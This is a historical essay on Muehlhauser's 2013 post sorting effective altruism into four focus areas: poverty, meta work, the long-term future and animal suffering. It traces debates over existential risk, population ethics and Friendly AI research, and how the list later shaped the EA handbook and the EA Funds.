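# Luke Muehlhauser's "Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism" (2013)

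## The 2013 post and the movement it described

*Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism* is a short blog post in which Luke Muehlhauser divided the effective altruism movement's work into four areas: poverty reduction, meta effective altruism, the long-term future and animal suffering. Effective altruism (EA) is both the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources and the movement of people who pursue it. Muehlhauser published the post on 8 July 2013 on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality, under the username lukeprog. At the time he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that worked on the risks of smarter-than-human AI.

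People remember the post because they kept using its list of focus areas. By 2018, according to *Effective altruism as global catastrophe mitigation*, effective altruists were joking that their four focus areas came from this one blog post. Muehlhauser had only meant to describe which groups came to a conference he had just attended and what they worked on.

### The movement in mid-2013

When Muehlhauser's post appeared in July 2013, the name "effective altruism" was less than two years old. The philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill tell the early history in their introduction to Ryan Carey's *The Effective Altruism Handbook* (2015). The charity evaluator GiveWell had been operating since 2007, and the community around LessWrong had been discussing since 2006 how people might correct their biases in order to do more good. In 2009 MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can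 in Oxford, for people willing to give away a significant share of what they had. 80,000 Hours, which applies the same thinking to careers, followed in February 2011. The name became official that December with the founding of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and its use grew considerably after Singer's TED talk went online in May 2013.

The movement was small. Giving What We Can had 64 members after its first year, according to *History of effective altruism*, an article on the EA Forum's wiki. Seventeen people voted on the name of the Centre, an umbrella charity that was never meant to have a public presence. *San Francisco* (2013), a meetup notice from June, places the movement in just two places, Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area had GiveWell, MIRI, Leverage Research and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning skills.

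The Effective Altruism Summit brought people from both places together for a week at the start of July. Leverage Research, which wanted to grow the movement, organised and hosted it. Muehlhauser (2013), writing in MIRI's July newsletter, reported "60+" attendees in Oakland. Holly Morgan, in *Effective Altruism Summit*, a daily blog for the charity The Life You Can Save, described sharing a house with 75 others. Singer spoke by Skype on the first evening. The investor Peter Thiel spoke on the second, and by Morgan's account he had funded some of the groups present. On the third day Morgan heard Rob Wiblin speak about the value of comparing causes and Holden Karnofsky speak about GiveWell, which he co-founded.

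CFAR's rationality training took up three of the seven days, and Morgan met many people who had come to effective altruism through LessWrong. Attendees probably had closer ties to the rationality community than the movement's donors did, and the list that grew out of that week may reflect this.

MIRI belonged to that community. Muehlhauser told its supporters in the newsletter that MIRI began in 2000 on the premise that creating Friendly AI, MIRI's term for smarter-than-human AI whose effects are good for humanity, might be an especially efficient way to do good. He was describing a decision from 2000 in the vocabulary of 2013. By his account, MIRI had moved from movement-building to research in 2013, had released six papers, and relied entirely on private donations.

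### The five traits and the four areas

Muehlhauser began with what the groups at the Summit had in common. He took his summary from Singer's TED talk: the heart makes people care about others, and the head makes sure that the caring does some good. Then, in *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, he listed five things that effective altruists tend to do:

- They care about people equally, wherever those people live, so the best cause will typically lie outside their own country.
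- They value causes by their consequences, which can include justice and fairness as well as happiness or health.
- They try to do roughly as much good as possible, and so look for unusually cost-effective causes.
- They think scientifically and quantitatively about which causes do the most good.
- They make significant changes to their own lives, such as switching careers or moving their donations.

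He added that aiming to do as much good as possible doesn't commit anyone to the view that explicit cost-effectiveness calculations are the best way to find the right cause.

Muehlhauser's wording here extends equal concern only across distance. The post brings in future people and animals later, under their own headings. Someone could accept all five traits and still see the value of only one of the four areas, so a shared outlook could not settle what effective altruists should work on.

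Muehlhauser listed the areas in rough order of their apparent size and visibility in the summer of 2013. He added that many people worked on several areas at once because they were unsure about both facts and values. He acknowledged that labels can be dangerous but defended them as an aid to memory and communication, and he noted that the same efforts could be divided in many other ways. The table gives the areas in his order, with the main groups he listed.

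| Focus area | What it covers | Organisations and their work in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty reduction | Economic benefit, better health, better education | GiveWell: charity research, recommending the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. Good Ventures: a foundation working closely with GiveWell. The Life You Can Save: pledges of a fraction of income. Giving What We Can: pledges of 10% of income, some charity evaluation. AidGrade: cost-effectiveness of types of aid |
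| Meta effective altruism | Promoting evidence-based altruism, helping effective altruists reach their potential, research on which area to choose | 80,000 Hours: career advice. CFAR: rationality training. Leverage Research: the Summit, the THINK network of student groups, a search for "mind hacks" |
| Long-term future | Fairly direct efforts to secure the well-being of the vast numbers of people who could live later, for example by reducing existential risk | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford: the main hub of existential risk research in the movement. MIRI: research towards Friendly AI, and the running of LessWrong |
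| Animal suffering | Reducing animal suffering cost-effectively | Effective Animal Activism: recommending The Humane League and Vegan Outreach |

Of the four focus areas, poverty reduction had the longest list of groups and the most organizations working on it from outside the movement. Muehlhauser thought the Gates Foundation had "one foot" in the area, since it paid for vaccinations in poor countries but also for less cost-effective work in rich ones. He thought effective altruists might later turn to economic or political change, citing the Chinese reforms that lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. He said GiveWell Labs and the Vannevar Group were starting to evaluate such indirect efforts, which are harder to assess than bed nets.

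Meta effective altruism is defined by a type of work, while the other three focus areas are defined by who benefits, so an organisation could easily fall under two headings. Muehlhauser noted that GiveWell did "quite a bit" of meta work on top of its charity research. He listed CFAR, which officially only taught reasoning, because in practice its staff cared about applying that reasoning to altruism and were closely involved in the EA community.

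Muehlhauser put work on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, under the long-term future. The post mentions AI only here, in MIRI's entry, as the technology that could one day make astronomical numbers of future people much better off. Muehlhauser also mentioned organisations that studied particular risks but did not necessarily share the movement's outlook, such as NASA, which searches for dangerous asteroids. He noted dissent from Karnofsky and the blogger Paul Christiano, who had argued that even if nearly all value lies in the long-term future, work on nearer goals such as reducing poverty might be more likely to realise it.

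Muehlhauser knew of only one organisation working on animal suffering. He argued for the area in a single sentence, saying that animals vastly outnumber humans and that more and more scientists believe many animals consciously feel pleasure and suffering.

The four focus areas look less abstract when matched to the organisations at the Summit. Muehlhauser named eight whose people had attended or spoken there. He placed GiveWell, The Life You Can Save and Giving What We Can under poverty reduction; 80,000 Hours, CFAR and Leverage Research under meta effective altruism; MIRI under the long-term future; and Effective Animal Activism under animal suffering. MIRI was Muehlhauser's own institute and had created CFAR, so it was involved in two of the four areas. It also ran LessWrong, where the post appeared.

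### Why environmentalism is missing

Muehlhauser considered adding "effective environmental altruism" as a fifth area. He called the environmental movement large and well-known, but left it out because he knew of few effective altruists who took environmentalism to be the most important cause for them "after closely investigating the above focus areas". By contrast, the groups and people he listed tended to have influenced one another and had explicitly considered all four areas.

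Muehlhauser listed a focus area if people within effective altruism had made it their main cause, and he couldn't find such a group for the environment. The list therefore included animal suffering because of a single small organisation, but left out the environment despite its worldwide movement. Climate change appears only under the long-term future, where he mentioned researchers who study its worst cases. He did not argue that environmental damage matters less than malaria or factory farming, or that it costs more to prevent. The post doesn't estimate scale or cost for any area, so readers can't use it to rank the world's problems.

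A test like this favours people who already talk to one another. An environmental group that had compared causes very carefully but had never met anyone from GiveWell or MIRI would have failed it. The result also depended on who Muehlhauser knew, as he acknowledged by writing "I'm not aware of many". He allowed that the environment or other areas might become a popular focus later.

There had certainly been contact between the groups, some of it recent, but how much they had influenced one another is less clear. In January 2014 Karnofsky met with Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and a transcript of their *conversation* about existential risk (2014) is available. Yudkowsky said that most of what he knew of Karnofsky's opinions on the subject came from the Summit, and Muehlhauser said that his last guess at them had apparently been wrong. Half a year after the post, the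 heads of two groups on its list were still working out what the other thought about one of the four focus areas.

### Cooperation, fundraising and GiveWell's version

The post ends with an appeal for cooperation, which Muehlhauser considered crucial for growth. He had been pleased to see the strands of the movement learning from each other, and he hoped that effective altruists would "go out of their way" to work together whichever area they favoured. Singer, advising the Summit over Skype, had also warned against infighting. Morgan went home optimistic about the groups working together but resolved to put more effort into preventing personal conflicts.

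Muehlhauser cited the post for this appeal in MIRI's July newsletter, where he told supporters that the world needed more effective altruists "of all kinds". The newsletter also asked for donations, which other donors had offered to match up to a total of $200,000 until 15 August, and described MIRI's subject as "the future's most important problem". MIRI was thus raising money on a ranking of causes that Muehlhauser kept out of the post. When a LessWrong reader pressed him in the comments to say more about the ethics of future people, he refused because a longer section would "stand out more than is compatible with my aims for the post". He said he was writing for newcomers and people outside the movement. His refusal suggests that he wasn't using the post to promote his own area, although a neutral-looking overview may have suited MIRI by placing a little-known AI institute beside GiveWell.

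On 13 August, five weeks after the post, GiveWell published a self-description, *Effective altruism*. It shares Muehlhauser's core idea of doing as much good as possible with one's money and time, and the readiness to rearrange a career around it, but it has no list of areas. GiveWell treated openness to any cause as part of what the term means, and contrasted it with committing to a cause up front out of personal interest. Muehlhauser had listed GiveWell under poverty reduction, which accurately described its recommendations that summer. Karnofsky conceded in the comments that the organisation had so far been very focused on measurable, short-term impact, and said that GiveWell Labs was meant to change this.

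GiveWell also described a split that is only implicit in Muehlhauser's headings. It wrote that some groups in the movement thought it important to work on philosophical questions, such as whether enabling a birth is as valuable as averting a death. GiveWell considered such questions important but often doubted that more study would help answer them, and preferred to spend its effort where investigation could make progress.

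Muehlhauser reworded one passage of the post, which now exists in two versions. In the EA Forum's copy of *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, the passage is headed "The far future" and says that many effective altruists value future people about as much as present ones "and therefore think" that nearly all potential value lies with the astronomical numbers of people who could live later. On LessWrong, the heading is now "The Long-Term Future" and the sentence reads "and think". Muehlhauser removed "therefore" after a commenter objected that the conclusion doesn't follow from equal concern alone. The reprint in Carey's handbook also has the older wording, so people who read the post there or on the EA Forum saw an inference that Muehlhauser had already withdrawn.

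## Why AI risk was placed under the long-term future

*Four focus areas of effective altruism* has no separate heading for AI. It discusses AI under the long-term future, in the entry on MIRI and, less directly, in the entry on the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), whose director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was then writing a book on machine superintelligence.

Muehlhauser presented Friendly AI as a benefit to people who don't exist yet, and he did not warn in the post that AI could kill people alive in 2013. He had published his reasons for presenting it this way a month earlier.

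### The case for Friendly AI research

In June 2013 Muehlhauser wrote *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* for the website of MIRI. He offered it as a sketch for others to discuss, since it is hard enough to work out the cost-effectiveness of bed nets and much harder to do so for attempts to shape the long-term future. He built on the PhD dissertation of the philosopher Nick Beckstead, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). In a footnote he gave a five-step version of the argument, which Beckstead had suggested without necessarily endorsing it:

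1. To a first approximation, only the future of humanity matters.
2. That future depends far more on how machine intelligence unfolds than on anything else.
3. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence unfold in a better way.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way of doing that.
5. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

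Steps 3 and 5 are conclusions, so only premises 1, 2 and 4 need support. Muehlhauser referred readers to Beckstead's dissertation for premise 1 and to Bostrom's unfinished book for most of premise 2. He thought premise 4 was the most dubious and least explored part of the argument.

Premise 2 rests on a claim about superintelligence. Muehlhauser believed that machines would probably surpass human intelligence unless a global catastrophe stopped science first. The values people had built into them, deliberately or by accident, might then override every other trend. He compared this to sending a probe to colonise distant solar systems that the expansion of the universe will soon put out of reach. What people do on Earth will affect those systems only if it changes what the probe contains. If AI is like the probe, better schools or a stable climate matter to the long-term future mainly through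 their effect on the people who build the AI.

Muehlhauser named three ways his argument could fail. Beckstead's moral assumptions might be wrong. Human influence on the long-term future might not come almost entirely through superintelligence. Or Friendly AI research might not, in 2013, be an especially efficient way to influence superintelligence. The alternatives he saw were research on AI strategy, better technological forecasting, better science in general, and spreading effective altruism and rationality. A month later he listed work of that last kind under meta effective altruism. A donor who cared most about AI could therefore choose CFAR over MIRI.

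Premises 1 and 2 concern the size of the problem. They don't show that an extra researcher or an extra dollar would help, and step 3 doesn't address this because it favours "any project" that improves matters, however slightly. Muehlhauser partly addressed it in a short 2014 profile of MIRI for a book on effective altruism, where he called Friendly AI research tractable, urgent and uncrowded. He wrote that perhaps fewer than five people in the world worked on it full-time, and that surveys of AI scientists pointed to smarter-than-human AI in the second half of the century, if not sooner.

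Tractability was the weak point. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), a transcript from October 2013, Karnofsky, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt and the biophysicist Dario Amodei questioned Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky about it. Yudkowsky argued that developers would have to design an AI for safety from the start, because they probably couldn't add a Friendly AI architecture to a finished system. Steinhardt thought more technical work on safety would let developers add it later, and he doubted that the mathematicians MIRI was recruiting had the best skills for the job. Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked why an AI with a learned vision module that nobody fully understood would necessarily be dangerous. All of them took AI seriously enough to argue about its design, but they disputed premise 4.

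### Bostrom and Beckstead on the size of the future

Premise 1 is much older than the post, and neither of the two main arguments for it is about AI. In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10 billion biological humans, which gives 10²³ people at any one time. By his estimate, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

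Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible should above all minimise existential risk, rather than hurry to settle space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could hasten or delay settlement by decades at most. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

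Beckstead argued for a broader conclusion from more cautious numbers. He thought it would be overconfident to give humanity's descendants less than a 1% chance of lasting another billion years on Earth. If they did last that long, he gave them at least a 1% chance of spreading to other stars and surviving until the last stars burn out, in about 100 trillion years. Multiplying the two 1% chances by 100 trillion years gives 10 billion expected years of civilisation. Beckstead considered these percentages reasonable betting odds, but he admitted that he was not very confident in his thesis and was defending it with "highly speculative arguments".

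To argue that a long future would be valuable, Beckstead divided history into long periods, gave each a value and added the values up. This required several moral assumptions. One, which he called Additionality, is that history as a whole is better with an added good period than with an added neutral one. Another is that the value of a period doesn't depend on what happens in other periods. To support this, he imagined leaders who plan an asteroid defence for the sake of future generations and then learn that a vast, happy civilisation existed long ago in an unreachable part of the universe. He thought it would be odd for them to decide that the defence now mattered much less.

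Beckstead's conclusion also differs from Bostrom's. He held that trajectory change, his term for a lasting change in the course of civilisation, matters most. Preventing extinction is one example, but so is a small permanent improvement in moral values or political institutions, which might be easier to bring about. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) similarly argues for improving futures in which humanity survives. Muehlhauser accepted Beckstead's point, which makes "the long-term future" a more accurate heading than "existential risk" would have been.

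The same reasoning lowers the priority of other areas on the list. Beckstead wrote that ending suffering on factory farms would do very little to shape the long-term future, and that he now considered this much less important, relative to other things, than he used to. A reader who accepts premise 1 in full will find it hard to treat the four areas as equally important.

### An example with illustrative numbers

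Suppose, for illustration, that a project lowers the risk of human extinction by 1 in 100 million, and that 10¹⁶ people will live in the future if humanity survives. A population of one billion would reach that total over a billion years if everyone lived for a century.

| Who counts | Calculation | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who could live in the future | 10¹⁶ × 1/100,000,000 | 100 million |
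| Only the 8 billion people now alive | 8 billion × 1/100,000,000 | 80 |

If the same money spent on bed nets would save 1,000 lives, the project is 100,000 times better than the nets on the first count and about 12 times worse on the second. The project and its chance of success are the same in both rows. The results differ only because of the Additionality assumption in Premise 1, under which each extra life counts as a gain. Only the first row uses that assumption.

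Even if a future life counted for only a thousandth of a present one, the project would still save the equivalent of about 100,000 lives. The nets would be the better choice only if the weight fell to about one hundred-thousandth. In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, an interview published nine days after the post, Muehlhauser (2013) asked Beckstead which views could resist his argument. Beckstead's answer fits this arithmetic. He said that among views about who counts, only a strict person-affecting view could plausibly resist it, meaning a view that gives no weight to creating people with good lives. A view on which extra happy periods add less and less value could also resist it, but only if the total had a ceiling or the added value fell very sharply.

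Beckstead rejected the strict view because it makes human extinction basically unimportant except where it harms people who exist anyway. Bostrom had argued that someone with a person-affecting view should still regard existential risk as very important, though not as overriding everything else. He calculated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, which puts it in the same range as world poverty and disease. He added that if some people alive today might survive long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, their personal stake could also be astronomical, and they would want technology to arrive quickly as well as safely.

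The example assumes the figure of 1 in 100 million, which premises 2 and 4 would have to justify. If the research achieved nothing, both rows would be zero, and if it made AI more dangerous, both would be negative. A bigger effect would strengthen the case based on living people alone. Cutting the risk by 1 in 1,000 would save 8 million of them in expectation, which is why some effective altruists later argued that AI risk needs no appeal to future generations. Muehlhauser didn't make that argument in the post, though Yudkowsky could have made it at the time, since he told Karnofsky in January 2014 that he thought of AI as "greater than 50 percent" rather than as a tail risk.

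### The dispute over "therefore"

The difference between 100 million and 80 was also at issue in the LessWrong comments on Muehlhauser's "therefore", which made astronomical value seem to follow from equal concern for future people. Adriano Mannino, who specialised in ethics, objected that the word made everyone who disagreed seem to value people less for being born later. He argued that a person can care equally about everyone, whenever they live, without wanting to fill the universe with happy people. In his view, failing to create someone wrongs nobody, while creating someone miserable clearly does harm.

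Beckstead replied that Mannino might still accept his conclusion that the course of the long-term future matters most. Beckstead's dissertation assumed that a future with great human influence would be good, but someone who doubted this could accept the conclusion and focus on different aspects of the future, such as preventing suffering. Mannino agreed and called the general conclusion "very obvious", but he disputed the narrower claim that bringing new people into existence is morally urgent.

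Brian Tomasik, whom Muehlhauser named in the post as an inspiration for work on animal suffering, gave the long-term future as much weight as MIRI did but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about extinction. In the comment thread, he accepted that at most people's rate of exchange between pleasure and pain, the future would probably contain more happiness than suffering. But he called that rate "insane" and thought that at his own rate, the future was almost certain to be bad on balance. According to Mannino, Tomasik believed that reducing existential risk did net harm.

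Muehlhauser deleted "therefore" but kept the rest, explaining that equal concern was a necessary but not sufficient part of the usual argument. The revised sentence no longer makes the bad inference, but it still puts equal concern next to astronomical value without the premise that connects them. Mannino complained, correctly, that the "therefore" was still implicit. He suggested writing that many effective altruists consider it valuable and urgent to create happy people, which would have told newcomers what they were being asked to believe. Equal concern may not even be necessary. As Mannino pointed out, anyone who thinks it extremely good to create happy people will reach a view close to Bostrom's and Beckstead's even if they value present people more, and the discounted version of the example supports his point.

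Muehlhauser had two reasons for declining. He wanted to keep the point about time because economists commonly discount future people. He also thought that talk of bringing "new" people into existence assumed presentism, the doctrine that only the present is real, which he thought modern physics had undermined. In the interview, Beckstead told him that this argument defeats only one of four versions of the person-affecting view, and only if its defenders state that version very precisely. Mannino also rejected presentism, so the argument didn't answer his objection.

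A better defence of the original wording draws on Hayden Wilkinson's point in *How to neglect the long term* that vast numbers of people will probably live in the future whatever anyone does now. Equal concern for them raises the stakes enormously, even without the claim that creating more people is good. This defence fits Muehlhauser's description of MIRI, whose goal was to make future people better off. It doesn't fit the post's main example of work on the long-term future, reducing existential risk, because extinction would leave nobody to be better or worse off. A strict person-affecting view counts against the defence even in MIRI's case because, as Bostrom noted, any large change in history leads to different people being conceived, so no particular future person ends up better off than they would have been.

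### Karnofsky and Christiano's dissent

Mannino attacked premise 1. Karnofsky and Christiano, whose dissent Muehlhauser included in the post, granted that premise but argued that even if the long-term future matters most, nearer-term work may serve it better. It could do so through what Beckstead called ripple effects, in which a cured child becomes a more productive adult, who helps others in turn. Muehlhauser had given an example in June, when he imagined that ending iodine deficiency in India might produce thousands of additional first-rate thinkers two generations later, though he didn't think this likely. In the interview, Beckstead cited Christiano's work on the value of prosperity and technological progress as relevant to this question. Beckstead had written in his dissertation that nobody knew whether broad or targeted efforts shaped the future best.

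In a January 2014 discussion of existential risk with Muehlhauser and colleagues, Karnofsky said that people who tried to visualise the distant future and plan for it had a "really bad" track record, while people who simply did good things had a very good one. He thought wealth and peace had made society better at handling strange emergencies, and he cited MIRI's existence as evidence. He compared general progress to a giant wave that people should keep pushing, and said MIRI was worried about one fish that the wave was carrying along.

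Karnofsky granted premise 1 only for the sake of argument. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with dirt on it. He was sure he wanted the dirt cleaned off but suspected that the value of making the painting larger would level off at some point. The "even if" in Muehlhauser's post correctly gives the form of Karnofsky's argument but doesn't show that Karnofsky also doubted the premise.

He still called existential risk "a great opportunity" with far too little funding and expected GiveWell to put substantial resources into it. He objected that people kept referring him to *Astronomical Waste*, which reaches its conclusion without asking whether existential risk is neglected. Yudkowsky agreed with the objection, although he reread the paper and found nothing false in it.

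The two sides differed most about AI itself. Muehlhauser worried that economic growth would speed up work on powerful AI more than work on Friendly AI, because many teams can work on powerful AI in parallel, while work on Friendly AI has to proceed step by step. Karnofsky thought advanced AI was "overwhelmingly likely" to turn out well if it arrived. Yudkowsky asked whether these different views of AI might explain the whole disagreement, and Karnofsky said it was possible. If so, the choice between bed nets and AI research depended more on a technical forecast, which Muehlhauser had left out of the post, than on the moral philosophy he had included.

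### Muehlhauser's stake in the argument

Muehlhauser didn't mention in the post that he ran MIRI, the institute the argument favoured, although many LessWrong readers probably knew. But several of his choices suggest that he wasn't writing only to promote it. He put FHI first in the section and gave space to two critics. In the June essay, on MIRI's own website, he singled out the premise that MIRI's research programme depended on as the most dubious. He also wrote there that he was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should try to build Friendly AI itself. When he and Yudkowsky revised MIRI's bylaws in early 2013, they compromised on a mission statement under which MIRI would do so only "as necessary".

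Muehlhauser may still have been biased. As MIRI's director, he could admit doubts about a premise and still find the conclusion easier to believe than an outsider would, and we can't tell from the text how he would have sorted the movement's work if he had been employed by GiveWell. On where AI belonged, there is some evidence from Karnofsky, who didn't share Muehlhauser's stake in MIRI and disagreed with it about strategy. He also grouped AI with the long-term future, telling Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that if he fully accepted their moral premise he would focus somewhat more on "extreme AI and the far future".

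## How the four areas became a standard list, 2014 to 2018

In the five years after the post, effective altruists came to treat Muehlhauser's four areas as the standard list of what their movement worked on. How much the post contributed to this is less clear. The strongest evidence is a reprint, which brought the post new readers, and links from writers, who must have had it in mind. Matching headings are weaker evidence, since two people can sort the same few organisations the same way without having read each other, and hearsay about what others took from the post is weaker still.

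### Reprints, links and matching headings

The oldest comment on the EA Forum's copy of *Four focus areas of effective altruism* dates from February 2014, so somebody had probably copied the post from LessWrong within eight months of its publication. At least one reader used the copy as a directory of organizations. In January 2015, they asked for a new link to Effective Animal Activism, which had become Animal Charity Evaluators and had new top charities.

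The Centre for Effective Altruism gave the post a more official standing in 2015, when it published Carey's handbook, which includes "Four Focus Areas" as the last of five chapters on cause selection. The first four chapters argue for giving overseas, growing the movement, preventing human extinction and taking animals seriously, which are Muehlhauser's four areas in his order. The handbook's chapters on organisations follow the same order: three groups that work on poverty, then 80,000 Hours and the fundraising group Charity Science, then MIRI, then Animal Charity Evaluators. Since the handbook includes the post, it looks as if Carey used it as a template, though an editor who ordered the areas by size could have arrived at the same order independently.

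In their introduction, Singer and MacAskill described the chapter as a summary of the causes that effective altruists "tend to focus on", which is how Muehlhauser had meant it. They also named climate change, gender inequality and the risk of war among the world's pressing problems, so they didn't think the four areas covered everything. But they introduced that part of the handbook with the question "Which cause should we pursue?", and a newcomer who read about the four areas there had good reason to take them as advice.

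The clearest early citation is Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Cooperation in a movement supporting diverse causes* (September 2014), which linked to Muehlhauser's post and opened with the same four causes, though it described the fourth, developing the movement, as a possible route to the other three. Cotton-Barratt argued that if two people share values but disagree about causes, one cause must still be the best use of the next dollar, so it makes sense for them to try to persuade each other. He also argued against pushing too hard, because other well-informed people have reached different conclusions, quarrels would damage the movement, small causes may run into diminishing returns, and people who spread out over several causes learn faster. Muehlhauser had only appealed for cooperation between the areas, whereas Cotton-Barratt explained why a movement devoted to doing the most good might sensibly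 keep more than one of them.

Michelle Hutchinson, who worked at the Centre, suggested in the comments that people be wary of asking each other "what cause do you support?", because the question encourages them to pick a side.

The forum software recorded links to the forum's copy of *Four focus areas of effective altruism* from only three posts and one comment between 2014 and 2018. The posts were Cotton-Barratt's, one from 2015 about people who give up vegetarianism, and one from 2018 that repeated the joke about the list's origin. The count probably misses links to the LessWrong original and links from outside the forums, and people can repeat the list without linking to it.

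MIRI's blog post *AI and Effective Altruism* (August 2015) used the list, but a footnote called the division into far-future, animal welfare, global poverty and "meta" areas "somewhat artificial". Its examples were people who had worked in more than one area. Ord had founded a poverty charity and was now a leading scholar of existential risk. Singer had promoted both poverty relief and animal welfare. The animal advocate David Pearce had made his name writing about the future, and Anna Salamon, who ran CFAR, had been a researcher at MIRI. These examples show that people cross the boundaries, which Muehlhauser had already noted, but not that the problems themselves overlap. The footnote doesn't name his post, so only the matching headings connect the two. But he had run MIRI until that June, and his colleagues there almost certainly knew of the post.

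In the same post, MIRI objected to the view, which it found in a Vox article by the journalist Dylan Matthews, that global poverty was a high-probability problem, animal suffering a medium-probability one and global catastrophe a low-probability one. MIRI thought an AI catastrophe was likely if nobody worked to prevent it, and wrote that it would turn to other projects if it thought the risk very small. Bostrom had contributed to the confusion by telling a conference audience that people had a "low" probability of making a difference. He explained to MIRI that he meant any one listener's chance of averting a catastrophe, not the chance of one happening. Muehlhauser's entry on the long-term future had stressed astronomical numbers of people and given no probabilities, so readers could have made the same mistake about it.

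### The four EA Funds

On 28 February 2017, donors became able to give to each of the four areas through EA Funds, which opened as a three-month trial. The Centre for Effective Altruism had proposed the service in *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017). Donors choose one or more causes, and an expert chooses the charities. The table shows donations reported in an update during the trial.

| Fund | Manager | Donated | Monthly recurring donations |
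|---|---|---|---|
| Global Health and Development | Elie Hassenfeld | $311,562 | $10,529 |
| Animal Welfare | Lewis Bollard | $161,824 | $4,756 |
| Long-Term Future (first announced as "Long-run future") | Nick Beckstead | $118,342 | $8,151 |
| EA Community (first announced as "Movement-building") | Nick Beckstead | $74,704 | $3,156 |

The Centre reported a total of $672,925 from 403 donors, slightly more than the sum of the four funds' figures. One donor gave $250,000 of that, so the totals are a poor guide to how popular each cause was. The recurring donations may be a better guide, and among them the long-term future comes second, well ahead of animals.

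The Centre used Muehlhauser's term "focus areas" in its announcement but mentioned neither him nor his post. It said that having four funds would keep the experiment simple, and that a wider variety could follow if it went well. All the managers worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy, whose judgement of charities the Centre respected most. The two funds under Beckstead continued work he was already doing with a group of donors, so at least half of the structure has a documented origin in that work. The match between the funds and Muehlhauser's four areas is therefore not evidence that the Centre based the funds on his post.

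The funds changed how people encountered the list. The website showed all four funds at once and asked donors how to divide their money, which encouraged them to split it between causes instead of giving everything to the one they thought best. There was no fund for donors who wanted to support political reform.

The four areas also came to include new kinds of work. Muehlhauser had found only one organisation working on animal suffering. Bollard's first grants, $180,000 for nine groups, paid for corporate campaigns for hens, research into cell-grown meat, and research on wild animal welfare. Beckstead's first grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was $14,838, all the money he then had available, for a new organisation that supported existential risk researchers.

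### Hutchinson's defence of the list

By the end of 2015 Hutchinson had tried to explain, in *Why do effective altruists support the causes we do?*, why effective altruists concentrated on so few causes. She counted three: global poverty, animal suffering and existential risk. People sometimes added "meta" as a fourth, but she considered it a way of working on the others, much as structural change is a way of reducing poverty.

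In her explanation, each cause corresponds to a group of beneficiaries: people alive now, non-human animals, and conscious beings who will live in the future. If well-being is what matters, these groups cover everyone who could benefit. She also had practical reasons for dividing them this way. Work that helps people today is easier to test than work aimed at the future, and its benefits are easier to gauge than those of work that helps animals. Projects for the same group also tend to have more in common with each other than with projects for other groups. Most people already draw these distinctions, so each group marks a direction in which they could widen their concern.

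The beneficiaries alone don't lead to the three causes, because there are many ways to help people alive now besides fighting poverty. Hutchinson set out four premises to fill the gap:

1. It is usually most effective to help those who are worst off.
2. "Fighting extreme poverty" covers anything that helps people in extreme poverty, including better trade policy or mobile phone coverage.
3. The most effective way to help animals is usually to reduce their suffering, not to increase their enjoyment.
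4. People who want to help future beings should focus on changes that can't be reversed.

For the first premise, she argued that the very poor still lack the cheapest forms of help, such as deworming tablets, which richer people already have. The second premise stretches the meaning of "poverty" to fit the heading, and isn't a claim about the world. She thought the third was very plausible but gave little argument for it.

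She illustrated the fourth premise with malaria. If extra money eradicates malaria in 2030 instead of 2070, the world gains 40 years without the disease, but malaria would have been eradicated anyway. A pandemic that killed everyone would be permanent. A change that lasts longer matters more if other things are equal, but they seldom are, and the premise doesn't account for how likely anyone is to succeed in preventing the pandemic. Karnofsky had based his 2013 dissent on that question.

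Hutchinson also argued that some of the movement's greatest gains in effectiveness had come from noticing neglected beneficiaries, and that no more gains of this kind were possible because the three groups left nobody out. Future improvements would have to come from new ways of helping, which are harder to find and would probably be smaller.

Daniel Dewey, who had discussed AI on a panel with Bostrom that summer, replied that her conclusion might be right but that the argument for it was invalid. Suppose effective altruists had started with a single group, "all conscious beings". That group also leaves nobody out, so by the same reasoning they should have stopped looking for new beneficiaries immediately, and they would have missed the benefits of separating animals from humans and future beings from present ones. Dewey thought it could help to divide the three groups further, because factory-farmed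 animals had turned out to be unusually easy to help and some group of wild animals or artificial beings might be too.

Dewey's reply is convincing, because a complete list of beneficiaries doesn't show which of them are neglected or cheap to help. Hutchinson (2016), in *Finding more effective causes*, credited him with the point and added that a useful group might cut across the existing ones, as people prone to depression do. She still thought it somewhat unlikely that anyone would find a cause that outdid the current ones. She called the risks from AI a "high bar to surpass" because they seemed major, perhaps about 100 years away, and possibly tractable.

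She also sketched two ways effective altruists might have arrived at their causes, by searching through every option or by steadily widening their circle of concern, but thought neither was accurate. Her premises are therefore reasons for keeping the list, regardless of who drew it up.

### Critics of the list

The oldest criticism appeared in a comment under the original *Four focus areas of effective altruism* on LessWrong. The commenter asked why politics was missing and gave the example of approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. The commenter argued that this tiny rule change would remove several senseless biases, and suspected that rationalists avoided politics because progress is hard to measure and arguments turn nasty. The commenter also asked Muehlhauser whether he was describing what effective altruists do or saying what they should do, and had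 no objection to a description but thought a recommendation would have to start from more basic principles.

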